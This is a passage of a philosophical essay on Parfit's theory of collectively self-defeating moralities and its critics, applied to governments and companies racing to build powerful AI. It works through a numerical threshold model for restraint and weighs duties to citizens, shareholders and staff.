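Fullhart uses the same separation to defend self-defeating theories in general. He argues that they are consistent, even though they seem to recommend and condemn the same conduct, because the two verdicts concern different sets of options. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other prisoner's choice is part of the circumstances when we ask what one prisoner should do, but both choices are open when we ask what the two should do together. So it can be true, in self-interested terms, that each should confess and that the pair should keep silent.

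Even a consistent theory would be of little use if it gave people two pieces of advice that they could not both follow. Fullhart argues that only the advice to each person, given what others are likely to do, can guide action. He imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship, all wearing bracelets that let the government track and shock them. The bracelets stop working for a few minutes. If everyone takes off their bracelet and revolts, the regime will fall. If only some do, the government will torture them for years and then execute them. Nobody has time to talk, and among so many people someone will almost certainly lose their nerve. It would be by far the best result if everyone took off their bracelet, but each person should keep theirs on. Fullhart compares the two kinds of advice to two advisers with the same values, one of whom ignores what you know about other people, and concludes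 that you should listen to the other.

He does not think this excuses everyone. In his example of the surgeons Slice and Patch, each rightly stays at home because the other will not come to the hospital. But each would have stayed at home even if the other had come, and we can blame them for that. In the dictatorship nobody is to blame, because it would be cruel to expect 100,000 people to take such a risk in perfect unison. Like the surgeons, a government that would have raced even if its rivals had held back could not excuse itself by pointing to them, if restraint would then have been best for its people.

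Fullhart's arguments undermine the idea that self-defeat is a defect in any theory about what people ought to do. But he allows that morality may have to meet some extra standard, so his arguments don't refute the premise that an acceptable morality must succeed collectively, though they leave Parfit to defend it.

### Stampedes, booths and aliens

Budolfson rejects that premise. He argues that any plausible morality is sometimes directly collectively self-defeating, and that the same is true of rationality and every other interesting kind of norm. In his simplest example, people are running in a huge stampede. Some of them will suffer moderate harm unless everyone stops at once. But clearly not everyone will stop, and anyone who does will suffer severe harm and help nobody. Each person therefore ought to keep running, and when they all do, some get hurt.

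Another of his cases involves no panic and no uncertainty about the facts. A thousand people in separate booths each choose between A and B, and all of them know what will follow:

| Choices | Each person who chose A | Each person who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| **All choose A** | Gains 99 units of good | – |
| **All choose B** | – | Gains 100 units of good |
| **Some choose A, some B** | Gains 10 units | Loses 100,000 units |

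They also know that everyone will do whatever morality requires. If everyone chooses B, the result is only one unit better than if everyone chooses A, and the risk of choosing B is enormous and obvious. Each can expect the others to avoid that risk, so each ought to choose A, and they all end up with 99 units when they could have had 100.

In a third case, where the loss is much greater, aliens make every family on Earth choose whether to cooperate or defect. If all cooperate, the aliens leave. If even one family defects, the aliens will destroy the Earth in a year, and until then the cooperating families will live in misery while the defecting families flourish. Budolfson argues that among a billion families, some would defect because they foresaw that others would, and that the world would then end without anyone having acted wrongly.

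Parfit can use his definition to answer the case of the booths. Suppose all thousand people choose B. Anyone who switched to A would have gained 10 units instead of 100 and ruined everyone else. So each person has made the outcome as good as he could, given the others' choices, and all have successfully followed C. This makes C indeterminate here, but not self-defeating.

Budolfson answers with a variant in which everyone gets 101 units if exactly one person chooses A. If all choose B, nobody has followed C, because any one of them could have improved the outcome by choosing A. Yet they get 100 units each, more than the 99 they get if all choose A. Budolfson concedes that everyone can still follow C and reach the best outcome if exactly one person chooses A. But nobody in the booths can know who that person should be. He objects that, on Parfit's definition, we can tell whether people have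 followed C only after they have chosen, whereas a moral theory ought to direct them beforehand.

He supports this with a version in which one person chooses for a thousand people. Her first option gives them a 99% chance of gaining 99 units each and a 1% chance of gaining 10, an expected gain of about 98 each. Her second gives them a 1% chance of gaining 100 units each and a 99% chance of losing 100,000, an expected loss of about 99,000 each. Any sensible consequentialist would tell her to take the first option, and Budolfson sees no relevant difference between her choice and that of someone in a booth. He therefore proposes to call a theory self-defeating when each person can be certain that following it will leave the aims it gives everyone worse achieved than if nobody followed it. By this definition C is sometimes self-defeating too, and Parfit's proof that C cannot be self-defeating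 does not apply.

The same case is a problem for a principle Parfit suggests in *On What Matters*. The principle is that we should follow the rules that would make things go best if everyone followed them, unless some people have already broken those rules, in which case we should do whatever is best given their acts. When the people in the booths choose, nobody has broken any rule, so the principle seems to require B, even though each person can foresee that choosing B will leave him 100,000 units worse off.

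Budolfson's point about guidance is a good one, but the stampede and the original booths differ from Parfit's central cases. In the stampede, each person would have every reason to stop running if everyone else were going to stop. In the booths, someone who was confident that the rest would choose B would choose B himself. Only people's expectations about one another prevent the better result. In a Parent's Dilemma, by contrast, M requires a mother to favour her own child even if she is certain that the other parent will not favour his. The five governments in the invented race were in her position, since racing was the dominant choice for each. Budolfson has refuted the claim that a true morality could never leave everyone worse off, but he has not shown that a morality is acceptable if it requires people to abandon a beneficial arrangement that they know everybody else is keeping.

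Budolfson questions how much the charge of self-defeat can show in practice. Suppose that each of us does better by not reducing pollution, but that we all do much worse if nobody reduces it than if everybody does. Budolfson rejects the common argument that each of us must cut back because otherwise we defeat our own aims. He thinks any such duty must have some other basis, such as the harm that the pollution does. Likewise, a government in an AI race might have a reason to hold back simply because racing endangers foreigners, whether or not its own people also lose when everyone races.

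### Self-defeat as a cost

Preston-Roedder accepts Parfit's objection to M on two conditions. Morality must be concerned with the kind of case in which the self-defeat arises, and it must be possible to revise the theory to remove the self-defeat. He thinks M meets both conditions, because morality is largely a system for regulating what people do in general and because Parfit has supplied a revision.

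Preston-Roedder then describes another way in which a theory can defeat its own aims, and adds a qualification that would also improve Parfit's principle. Some philosophers, including Nagel, have argued that people would have a more valuable status if they had moral rights, and that this is some reason to believe they do. This argument looks like wishful thinking, but Preston-Roedder tries to make sense of it by supposing that any plausible morality gives us the aim of making the world better in some respect. If the mere truth of a theory would make the world worse in that respect, whatever anyone did or believed, the theory undermines one of its own aims.

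C may be an example. If C is true, people are almost always required to do whatever is best overall, so they usually act wrongly when they choose a career or a hobby for their own reasons. If the freedom to shape one's own life without wrongdoing is valuable in itself, the truth of C would deprive everyone of something valuable, even though C's only ultimate aim is that things go as well as possible. So C may be open to this other charge, although it is immune to direct collective self-defeat as Parfit defines it.

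One objection is that such reasoning could prove almost anything. It would be nice if pain were not bad for us, but that is no reason to think it isn't bad. Preston-Roedder replies that principles about how people may act, and how others may treat them, can make their situation freer or fairer, whereas a principle that declared illness harmless would not make the flu any easier to bear. Even for principles of this kind, he takes the argument to give only some reason to reject a theory. A theory may undermine one of its aims and still be correct if removing the fault would do comparable damage to its other aims.

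With this qualification, Parfit's principle would be that direct collective self-defeat counts against a morality unless removing it would do as much harm as good. This is weaker than his own version, and it is compatible with Budolfson's examples. In the stampede, a rule that required everyone to stop whatever the others did would remove the self-defeat, but anyone who obeyed it while the rest kept running would suffer severe harm for nothing. A sensible morality can reject such a rule. Removing self-defeat may also do less visible harm. Fullhart, following Preston-Roedder, points out that living under a more impartial code might itself deprive people of moral support for their special relationships, and so partly undermine the aims the code was meant to serve.

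The fishermen seem to give up little by adopting a rule that avoids self-defeat, because a parent can restrict his catch when enough others do and still love his children. In a race to build powerful AI, how much a government gives up depends on what the rule requires when its rivals keep racing. If the rule required restraint regardless of what the others did, that government's people would be worse off than if it had raced too.

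## Parfit's revision and the reply that ordinary morality already requires cooperation

Under Parfit's revised morality, R, a government doesn't have to hold back while all its rivals race. R keeps common-sense morality, M, unchanged in ordinary circumstances and adds three claims for cases where M is directly collectively self-defeating. How much these claims require of a person depends on how many others that person expects to cooperate.

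### The three claims

Parfit divides a moral theory into parts. Its Ideal Act Theory covers what the members of a group should all do, assuming that they all try and all succeed. Its Practical Act Theory covers what each person ought to do, given that people are often unsure of the effects of their acts and that some people will act wrongly. Other parts cover motives, blame and remorse. He starts with the ideal part because it sets out a morality's ultimate aims and because it is the part of M that is self-defeating.

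His first claim, R1, revises that part so that when M is self-defeating, everyone in the group should ideally do whatever will better achieve the M-given aims of each. For example, each parent in a Parent's Dilemma should help the other's child, and every parent fishing in the overfished lake should restrict his catch.

If some of the fishermen go on overfishing, R1 no longer applies, and the others still need to know what to do. A natural answer is that each should hold back as long as enough others do. To define "enough", Parfit considers a public good that will benefit the parents' children but depends on voluntary contributions. He assumes for simplicity that no contribution is wasted. A parent who contributes alone makes his own children worse off, but if all contribute, all the children are better off than if nobody had. So there must be some smallest number of contributors, k, at which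 each contributor's children do better than if nobody had contributed. Under R2, each parent ought to contribute if he believes there will be at least k contributors.

R3 extends the idea to all special obligations, including those of teachers, doctors, lawyers and governments. When M is self-defeating, each agent ought to give no priority to his own people if he believes that at least k others will do likewise. This demand is strong but limited. A government following R3 would count foreigners equally when deciding whether to join in restraint, but could still favour its own citizens when building schools and hospitals.

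### The threshold in the five-government race

In the invented race among five governments, each government that raced brought its own people a benefit of 2.5 and cost every people 1. The results depend on how many governments restrain themselves:

| Governments restraining themselves | People of each restrainer | People of each racer |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | −2.5 |
| **1** | −4 | −1.5 |
| **2** | −3 | −0.5 |
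| **3** | −2 | 0.5 |
| **4** | −1 | 1.5 |
| **5** | 0 | – |

When nobody holds back, each people ends up at −2.5. If two hold back, their own peoples do worse, at −3, but if three hold back, their peoples do better, at −2, so k is 3.

Let *r* be the number of governments that restrain themselves. Each of the other *n* − *r* governments races and makes every people worse off by *d*, so a restrainer's people end up at −(*n* − *r*)*d*. If all *n* governments race, each people ends up at *b* − *nd*. A restrainer's people are therefore better off than if all had raced when *rd* is greater than *b*, which makes *k* the smallest whole number above *b*/*d*. The condition for self-defeat, *d* < *b* < *nd*, places *b*/*d* between 1 and *n*, so at least two governments must restrain themselves, and restraint by all *n* is always enough.

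Adding countries does not change k if *b* and *d* stay the same, so three restrainers are enough among ten countries as well as among five. But if each racer does a fixed total harm of 5, shared equally by all the countries, then *d* falls as the group grows, and k rises from 3 with five countries to 6 with ten.

Parfit's wording leaves some doubt about whether k includes the deciding agent. R2 refers to k contributors, but R3 refers to k others. Suppose exactly three of the five governments are willing to hold back. Each of them can count on only two others, so if R3 requires three others, all three may race, even though together they could have done better for their own peoples. Adams restates R so that it requires only k − 1 others, which fits the reasoning behind the threshold better. On his version, a government in this race should hold back if it expects at least two others to do so.

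Concern for its own people is not enough to make a government join in restraint, so a moral claim is still needed. Three governments that hold back together raise their peoples from −2.5, the result of universal racing, to −2. But any one of them could raise its own people to −0.5 by racing while the other two held back. Restraint leaves a government's own people 1.5 worse off however many others restrain themselves, so a government that cared only about its own people would always race. Discussing parents, Parfit likewise rejects the objection that concern for one's own makes a moral claim unnecessary. He adds that the children of a parent who contributes nothing are free riders, who do better than the contributors' children because the contributors did less than they could have for their own.

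R2 can require people to give up a lot for a small return. Suppose the benefit of racing is 2.9 instead of 2.5, which leaves k at 3. If three governments hold back, their peoples go from −2.1 to −2, while the peoples of the two that race go from −2.1 to 0.9. Each restrainer could have done 1.9 better for its own people by racing, and holding back together gains their peoples only 0.1 each compared with a race that everyone joined. Parfit claims only that k is a plausible threshold. Someone who cared about fairness among the governments might set it higher, so that those who hold back keep a larger share of the benefit of restraint.

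R does not guarantee a good result either. If each of the five governments expects all the others to race, R requires none of them to hold back, and each people may end up at −2.5. If each expects the others to hold back, R requires all of them to hold back, and each people ends up at 0. Since everyone can follow R and reach the better result, following R is not certain to make things worse, so R is not self-defeating by Parfit's definition. But R does have the lesser fault that he found in consequentialism (C), since it does not determine which of the two things people will do. When all five race because they distrust one another, they fall short of what R1 says they should ideally do, though no single government has acted wrongly.

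Adams questions whether a claim about what everyone should ideally do has any use. Since people will never all follow any moral theory perfectly, he doubts that we can object to M on the grounds that its aims would be better achieved if everyone perfectly followed another theory. Parfit expects some philosophers to find R1 superfluous, and replies that asking what we should all ideally do is at worst unnecessary. Adams's doubt applies less to R2, which already allows for people who won't cooperate.

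### Parents' love and governments' loyalties

Parfit doesn't think people should always be disposed to act as R requires. He thinks parents should go on loving their children, even though love will sometimes make them unable to do what R1 and R2 require, as in the case of the two strangers whose eight children were in danger.

He regards this as an exception for extreme cases. Most public goods require some money, time or effort, and a parent can contribute to them and still love his children.

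The exception is harder to justify for other special obligations. Parfit writes that governments ought to be able to set aside the priority they give their own citizens when doing so would be better for all their citizens. He gives no separate argument for this, but the contrast with parents suggests one. A child needs a parent who cannot weigh her coolly against other children, whereas citizens need protection and fair treatment, which officials can provide without loving each citizen as a parent loves a child. A government's inability to set its priority aside would make its own citizens less safe, with no benefit comparable to a parent's love.

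### Why the revision stops short of impartiality

R is complicated because people must work out whether M is self-defeating before they know which rules apply. Parfit describes a simpler alternative, N, which makes M wholly agent-neutral. Under N, everyone should always do whatever best achieves everybody's M-given aims on the whole. He finds N theoretically more appealing than R, and his argument can seem to extend to it. What he calls the All-Inclusive Case consists of every situation in which someone could either promote his own M-given aims or do more for other people's, so it contains everything about which M and N disagree. If M ought to give way to impartiality in that case, we should accept N.

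The extension fails because not everyone would gain by moving from M to N, so M is not self-defeating in the All-Inclusive Case. One might try to remove the exceptions, the rich and powerful, by asking them to choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know they were rich. Parfit thinks this may be a fair demand on someone who has no morality yet and is learning what moral reasoning involves. But he is addressing people who already believe M, and he cannot make them ignore who their own people are. He could still object that M achieves less in total, but this assumes agent-neutrality, which his argument was supposed to establish.

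Adams also points out that N needs a principle for adding up everyone's aims, and Parfit doesn't supply one. Adams adds that N might require an oppressive degree of conformity, since people could avoid conflict only by all pursuing the same purposes.

Parfit does not go as far as N, but he believes that R brings M closer to C. In the cases it covers, R gives everyone common aims, as C does. Under C, people should also have many of the loves and loyalties that M requires, because people without them would make the world worse. Parfit hopes that philosophers can develop a "Unified Theory" that combines revised versions of M and C.

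Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, rejects this claim. He argues that the revisions, even if we accept them, bring M no closer to C. Adams agrees, and his explanation is persuasive. R applies only where everybody's own people would do better if all cooperated. In such cases loyalty and impartial benevolence do not deeply conflict, and no child or citizen can reasonably feel betrayed by a protector who cooperates. M and C disagree most deeply in cases where R does not apply, because universal partiality is better for some people and worse for others. If all countries spent their health budgets at home, for example, the citizens of rich countries might do better than under C, and those of poor countries worse.

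R and C have different implications even in the five-government race. Under C, a government should restrain itself even if no other government does. But if the priority it gives its own people is strong enough to make M self-defeating here, then under R it should race unless it expects at least two others to hold back.

### Promises and fairness

Several philosophers have replied that R is unnecessary because M already requires people to cooperate. Parfit himself supplies part of their case. He points out that if the parents could communicate, M would require them to make a joint conditional promise, each agreeing not to favour his own child if all the others agree to the same. Since M also includes a duty to keep promises, making this promise would change what M requires of the parents without their giving up M.

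Whether this works for larger groups depends on the condition. Suppose the five governments draw up a pact that takes effect only if all five sign. A government that refuses leaves its people at −2.5, and one that signs brings them to 0, so under M it ought to sign. Now suppose the pact takes effect with any three signatures, three governments have already signed, and one of the other two is certain to race. If the last government signs, its people end up at −1. If it stays out and races, they end up at 0.5, so under M it ought to stay out. The third government to sign had a reason to do so, because otherwise the pact would have failed and its people would have ended up at −2.5 instead of −2. M therefore supports a joint promise only among parties whose participation is necessary to it.

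Once all five have signed, each government could still do 1.5 better for its people by breaking its promise, if this would not change what the others did. So the promise prevents self-defeat only if, under M, keeping it comes before the priority for one's own people. Ordinary morality allows a parent to break a minor promise if doing so spares her child a serious injury. It presumably allows this less readily when other parents have relied on her promise and let their own children bear a risk.

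In *A Defense of Common Sense Morality* (1986), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik extended the reply to people who have promised nothing. As Adams reports his argument, M already implies that the fishermen should make a concerted effort to limit their catch if they can. It also implies that when enough of them are doing so, it is unfair, and therefore wrong, for another to fish without restraint and make his children free riders. Like R2, this duty of fairness applies when enough others are cooperating, and it requires a parent to do less for his own children than he could.

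Since Parfit also appeals to free riding, he and Kuflik mainly disagree about whether M already contains the duty or needs to be revised to include it. According to Adams, Parfit granted Kuflik's point in "Comments", his 1986 replies to critics in the journal *Ethics*. Hammerton calls a passage in those replies a significant concession to critics including Kuflik, Gruzalski, Lanning Sowden and Kieran Setiya. On Hammerton's account, these critics all hold that M already contains rules or assumptions that prevent self-defeat. The title of a 2007 paper by Piotr Bołtuć, *Why Common Sense Morality is Not Collectively Self-Defeating*, states a similar conclusion.

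Kuflik's argument is strongest for the fishermen. Most people would condemn a man who overfished a lake while his neighbours went short to preserve it, even if he did it for his children. If M contains a duty not to overfish in such a case, and ranks it above a parent's priority for his own children, then Parfit was wrong about what M requires here but right about what the fishermen ought to do.

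His argument is weaker for two parents who are strangers. Suppose a mother knows that the other parent will save her child from a broken leg, whatever she does. She can either spare her child a broken wrist as well or save the other child's leg. She may owe the other parent something for his help, but they have no shared practice for her to exploit, and many people would think she may still put her own child first. In that case R adds something to M. It also does so wherever ordinary morality recognises a duty of fairness but gives it too little weight to override the claims of one's own people.

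### Whether M gives people the aims Parfit assumes

Gruzalski also tries to narrow the charge of self-defeat, arguing that it does not apply to M insofar as M concerns only rights, our duties to our own people involve comparative goods, or M is a morality of following rules. A comparative good consists in how someone stands in relation to others. If parents coach their children to come first in the same examination, one child's lower place is another's higher place, so the parents cannot all fail by coaching. The same was true of governments whose only aim was for their own country to be first in AI.

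Rights and rules raise a different problem. Parfit treats every requirement as an aim, so a morality that forbids five kinds of act gives me the aim that I never act in those ways. Sowden suggested that the argument rests on consequentialist assumptions, and Adams develops this by distinguishing two kinds of aim. The aim "that I never break a promise" describes an outcome, which someone else could help bring about by keeping me away from temptation. The aim "not to break a promise" concerns only what I do now, and nobody else can have that aim about my conduct.

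Adams gives the example of a doctor who ought to do her best for her patients. If her aim is the outcome that she does the best for her patients over her whole career, she might give today's patient less than the best treatment to earn money for equipment that would help more patients later. If her aim is the action of doing her best for the patient in front of her, she does that even though she foresees that her later patients will get worse care than they could have had. Many people would say she ought to do this if enough is at stake for today's patient. They already accept that acting on the principle may lead to worse results by its own standard, so Adams sees no reason why they should regard such results as a failure in the theory's own terms.

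This is a good objection to some of the cases against M. It applies to the parents who could each free more of the other's time for teaching, if their duty is simply to teach their children when they can. But it is weak against the first two Parent's Dilemmas, or against a race that endangers citizens' safety, because the aims in those cases concern what happens to the children or the citizens.

### Agent-relative consequentialism

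The dispute over Parfit's revision has reappeared in a debate about a newer theory, agent-relative consequentialism. The theory keeps the idea that everyone should always do whatever has the best consequences, but ranks outcomes differently for different agents. It can therefore forbid someone to kill one innocent person even to prevent others from killing several, because a killing she commits is worse *relative to her* than several killings by other people. Hammerton credits the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen with first presenting the idea, in 1982. Its defenders like it because it combines the simple structure of consequentialism with prohibitions that most people accept.

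Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau argue in *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) that the theory violates a principle they find overwhelmingly plausible. There should be no possible situation in which a moral theory gives everyone more reason to prefer the world where all act wrongly to the world where all act rightly. They test the theory with the case of Charlie and Debbie, the two would-be killers with one dose of a drug each, which they call Thirst for Blood. The number of children each kills depends on who gets the doses:

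| | Debbie treats herself | Debbie treats Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| **Charlie treats himself** | Charlie kills 2, Debbie kills 2 | Charlie kills 0, Debbie kills 3 |
| **Charlie treats Debbie** | Charlie kills 3, Debbie kills 0 | Charlie kills 1, Debbie kills 1 |

If each person's ranking gives the most weight to their own killings, each ought to take their own dose. But then each kills two children, and by both rankings it would have been better if they had acted wrongly by swapping doses and killed one each.

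Hammerton replies that this is Parfit's problem in different words. A Parent's Dilemma also violates the principle, so the difficulty affects any agent-relative theory that tells people which outcomes to prefer. He shows that the two problems are the same if an agent has more moral reason to prefer one outcome to another exactly when the first better achieves the aims the theory gives that agent. Some philosophers would reject this condition, because they think it wrong to kill one person to save five but also think the agent ought to prefer the outcome in which the five live. Their theory could be directly collectively self-defeating without violating Forcehimes and Semrau's principle. But Hammerton thinks the problems are similar enough that a solution to one will generally work for the other.

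He cannot simply add R1 and R2 to agent-relative consequentialism, because a consequentialist theory has only one requirement, to bring about the best outcome. Instead he changes the rankings with two principles. A1 applies when universal compliance would be worse relative to everyone than universal non-compliance. It makes each agent's ranking put the outcome in which all cooperate above every outcome in which they do not. A2 applies when some people do not cooperate. It makes your ranking put any outcome in which you are one of at least k cooperators above every outcome in which you are not.

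These principles remove the conflict, but they change the theory more than their simple form suggests. Before, the best outcome relative to Charlie was the one in which he killed nobody and Debbie killed three. Under A1, he has to prefer the outcome in which each kills one child, so his ranking no longer depends only on how many people he kills. A2 can be even more demanding. In the five-government race, a government that ranked outcomes by A2 would have to prefer being one of three restrainers, with its people at −2, to racing while the other four held back, with its people at 1.5. It would have to prefer cooperation however much worse its own people fared as a result.

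Hammerton considers the objection that A1 and A2 are ad hoc because he designed them to fit exactly the cases that cause trouble. He gives three replies. First, it is legitimate to make a small revision to an otherwise plausible theory to meet a serious objection, especially since many agent-relative theories already contain a variety of principles. Second, the revisions correct what Parfit considered a general mistake in moral thinking, which is to ignore the effects of what people do together. Third, if Kuflik and the other critics are right that M never needed revising, then agent-relative consequentialism doesn't need A1 and A2 either, since it builds the rules of M into its rankings.

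The appeal to a general mistake is weaker than it looks, because Parfit later rejected that diagnosis. In *What We Together Do*, a draft he described as very rough, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He explained what each man did wrong in the case of the two simultaneous shots by appealing to what that man had reason to believe. If neither knew that the other was about to shoot, each had every reason to think that he was shortening the victim's life.

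He gives a similar explanation of small contributions to a large good. Suppose many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to many wounded men in a desert. One pint gives each man only a drop, but those drops add up to a real benefit, so each person has a reason to contribute that does not depend on what the whole group achieves. That reason is enough for a consequentialist. In the five-government race, too, a single government's restraint does more good than harm if everyone's welfare counts equally. But a believer in M counts the loss to her own people more heavily, so the effects of her act may not give her enough reason to hold back. Without the appeal to what people do together, the case for R depends more on the premise that morality is a collective code.

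Fairness offers a better answer to the charge that the revisions are ad hoc. People who would blame a fisherman for taking advantage of his neighbours' restraint would also blame a passenger who never pays his fare or a flatmate who never cleans the kitchen, even if they had never heard of collective self-defeat.

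## What governments and companies owe to their own people

Parfit's argument is about a morality, so it applies to a race only if the racers are following that morality. A president who races to stay in office, or a founder who races to get rich, acts from self-interest. If such people all end up worse off, they are in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, which Parfit did not regard as an objection to the self-interest theory. A race counts against common-sense morality, M, only if a government or company owes it to particular people to race. A racer may also have a third motive, to do what is best for everyone, if it believes it would build powerful AI more safely than its rivals. All three motives can lead to the same conduct, and one person may have all of them.

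Governments and companies also act through individuals who have families. Dietz (2021), in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, describes a case where two people are about to save two strangers when one rescuer learns that his own child is in danger. Dietz argues that this parent ought to save his child, although the pair, as a group, ought to save the strangers. An engineer who keeps working on an unsafe system to support her family may be following M even if the company that employs her is not. But the parties to an AI race are the governments and companies, so what matters is whom *they* have obligations to.

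### Why a government may favour its citizens

Philosophers give several reasons why governments may favour their citizens, and these reasons support different aims. A government might want its citizens to be safe, want to be the one that makes them safe, or want its country to lead.

The simplest view is that a government is its citizens' representative or trustee. They give it power and money, which it must use on their behalf. This supports giving the government the aim that its citizens be safe, since they are no worse off if somebody else removes a danger. Strumia (2024), in *The Citizen as Other*, adds that citizens belong to humanity as well as to a state, and that the state acts for them in both capacities. Strumia writes about migration, but the point applies more generally. If citizens have duties to foreigners, a government that represents them should help them fulfil those duties.

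Other philosophers appeal to what is distinctive about living under one state. *Crisis Nationalism* (Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of this view. In one, a state forces its citizens to obey its laws, and so owes them a justification that it does not owe to outsiders. In the other, citizens jointly sustain the courts, roads and schools on which all their incomes depend, and so owe one another a fair return. These arguments mainly concern inequality within a country, and it would take much more argument to derive a duty to win a technological race from them.

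Thomas Hurka, in *The Justification of National Partiality* (1997), asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family, which most people approve of, or one's race, which most people condemn. According to *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, he bases partiality on a shared history of doing good or suffering evil, and thinks it is stronger the more the people have interacted and the more good they have done. A nation's history consists largely of building institutions, preserving a way of life and protecting people's basic interests. This supports the aim that citizens be safe, and perhaps also the aim that their own institutions keep them safe, because citizens protected by a foreign power might be just as secure but would no longer be continuing what they had built together.

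The political philosopher David Miller appeals to national community. In a passage that Beaton and colleagues quote, he describes nations as communities whose members believe they owe one another more aid than they owe human beings generally. Because this aid is mutual, his view also gives some support to a nation's aim of protecting its own members. Neither view gives a nation much reason to want to be ahead of others.

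A government might think it owes its citizens a lead in AI as a source of national pride. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan observes that people gain self-esteem from belonging to a nation, and that this may require a sense that their nation is superior in some respects. But he argues that people can also get belonging and self-esteem from many overlapping groups, such as those based on their work, region, politics or sport. They would then depend less on their nation being superior to others.

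Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argues that a government's duties to its citizens are at root the same duties that everyone has to everyone. People sometimes fulfil such duties better by dividing them up. If hundreds of people on a beach swam out to save one drowning person, they would get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with one doctor each than with a small share of every doctor's time. In Goodin's view, national boundaries likewise assign each government a group of people to protect.

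McMahan raises two objections to arguments of this kind. The first is that no parent could think her special responsibility for her child was merely a matter of administrative efficiency. The second is that rich countries are often better able to provide food and medicine to the world's poorest people than their compatriots are, so an efficient division of labour would look very different from M. The first objection is weaker for governments than for parents, since it is not absurd to think that a government has its duties because somebody has to do the job.

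The aim that citizens be safe can be collectively self-defeating, as in the invented race among five governments. The aim that each government be the one to make its citizens safe can be too. Suppose the figures in that race measure how well each government can protect its people. A government that races gains 2.5, perhaps from better defences against hackers, but it also spreads dangerous techniques that make every government's task harder by 1. Each government is therefore 1.5 better able to protect its people if it races, whatever the others do, but if all five race, each is 2.5 less able to do so than if none had. Only the aim of leading cannot be collectively self-defeating, because countries cannot all fall in rank, but it also has the weakest moral support.

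This kind of self-defeat would not refute Goodin's view. If governments that each look after their own citizens leave all citizens in danger, the division of labour has failed in its purpose. Since Goodin allows general duties to override special ones in exceptional circumstances, he could conclude, without Parfit's revision, that governments ought to hold back together. Self-defeat is a more serious objection for those who, like Hurka and Miller, think the relation between fellow citizens matters in itself.

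### Benefits at home and risks abroad

None of these philosophers thinks a government may do whatever it likes to foreigners for its citizens' sake. McMahan calls that view "implausibly extreme". According to Beaton and colleagues, even philosophers who think national ties matter in themselves accept that foreigners' basic human rights limit what a government may do for its citizens.

Miller thinks it is permissible for a government with too little flu vaccine for everyone at risk to treat its own vulnerable citizens first, even if some foreigners are more vulnerable and will get no vaccine from their own health services. Beaton and colleagues compare this with the Covid-19 pandemic. Rich countries, with 14% of the world's population, had secured 53% of the most promising vaccines, and some had bought more doses than they needed. Beaton and colleagues argue that this was more than a failure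 to help, because it deprived others of vaccines they could otherwise have obtained.

Goodin goes further, arguing that a government must sometimes take more care with foreigners than with its own citizens. He treats international law as a rough guide to our settled moral principles. Under that law, a government may dam a river or allow factory fumes when this harms its own citizens, but not when it harms people across a border. When Goodin was writing, American law limited the liability of a nuclear plant's operator to $560 million. He argues that if an accident at a reactor in Detroit had spread pollution to Canada, this limit would not have applied to Canadians' claims under international law.

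One explanation Goodin considers is that citizens can fairly bear some burdens because they share in the benefits of the policies that impose them, while foreigners usually do not. An AI disaster that crossed borders would therefore harm many people who had not shared in the benefits of building it. Most countries are not building powerful AI and cannot slow down those that are, so their governments can do little to protect their people from such a disaster. Goodin holds that when a person's assigned protector cannot do its job, responsibility falls on all states together, just as a hospital's whole staff is responsible for a patient whom a clerk forgot to assign to a doctor. On this view, it would be wrong for the racing governments to press their own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people in these other countries.

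This limit is a problem for Parfit's argument as well as for the racers. If M forbids governments to impose grave risks on foreigners, a government that does so by racing is not successfully following M. The harm that results when they all race is then no objection to M, because M already required each of them to hold back. In the Parent's Dilemmas, by contrast, a mother who protected her own child from a broken wrist failed to prevent the other child's broken leg but did not cause it.

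In a race with few parties, a government can't easily claim that its own contribution to the danger is too small to count. If five governments contribute equally to a 5% risk of a global disaster, each adds about one percentage point, which is still a grave risk to impose on billions of people.

There are two better replies. First, a government may claim that it is defending its citizens against a threat from a rival, and most people think that self-defence can justify imposing some risk on bystanders. How much risk it can justify depends partly on how bad the rival's victory would be. Second, some of the losses in a race are wasted money rather than danger. Governments may spend huge sums on data centres and weapons only to stay level with one another, and M does not usually forbid a country to compete in ways that cost its rivals money. Parfit's argument therefore applies best to races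 that governments enter in self-defence, or whose main cost is waste. M already forbids a government to endanger the world merely to make its citizens richer.

### Shareholders, staff and customers

Companies have special obligations too. Parfit's list includes duties to clients, colleagues and those whom one represents, and the last of these could cover shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that a corporate executive is the employee of the company's owners, and should usually make them as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. If he is right, a manager who slows AI development for the sake of strangers is spending the owners' money. This duty is agent-relative because it gives each manager the aim of making money for their own company's owners.

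But managers' duty to shareholders is fairly light. Under M, the priority for one's own people outweighs only *somewhat* greater harms to strangers, and a stranger's death is far worse than a smaller dividend. If five companies had the same figures as the five governments, M would require each to race only if it valued a unit of its own people's welfare more than about 2.7 times as much as a unit of other people's. It is hard to believe that managers owe their shareholders that much. Friedman's view does not require it either, if ordinary ethical custom forbids endangering people for profit.

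Racing may not even serve shareholders. A pension fund that owns shares in all the leading AI companies gains little when one takes customers from another, and it loses if a serious accident damages the whole industry. The law also does not always put shareholders first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects.

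Duties to staff are narrower still. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* uses an example from the philosopher Sarah Stroud to show that some relationships give people special reasons only for certain goods and in certain settings. A member of a quintet may be permitted to help its cellist buy a new bow instead of giving the money to famine relief, because the quintet needs her to have one, but he would not have the same case for helping with expenses unrelated to their playing. An employer similarly owes its staff fair pay, safe conditions and honest treatment, but these duties do not require it to beat every rival. A company owes its customers a product that works as promised, which is partly a reason to spend longer on testing.

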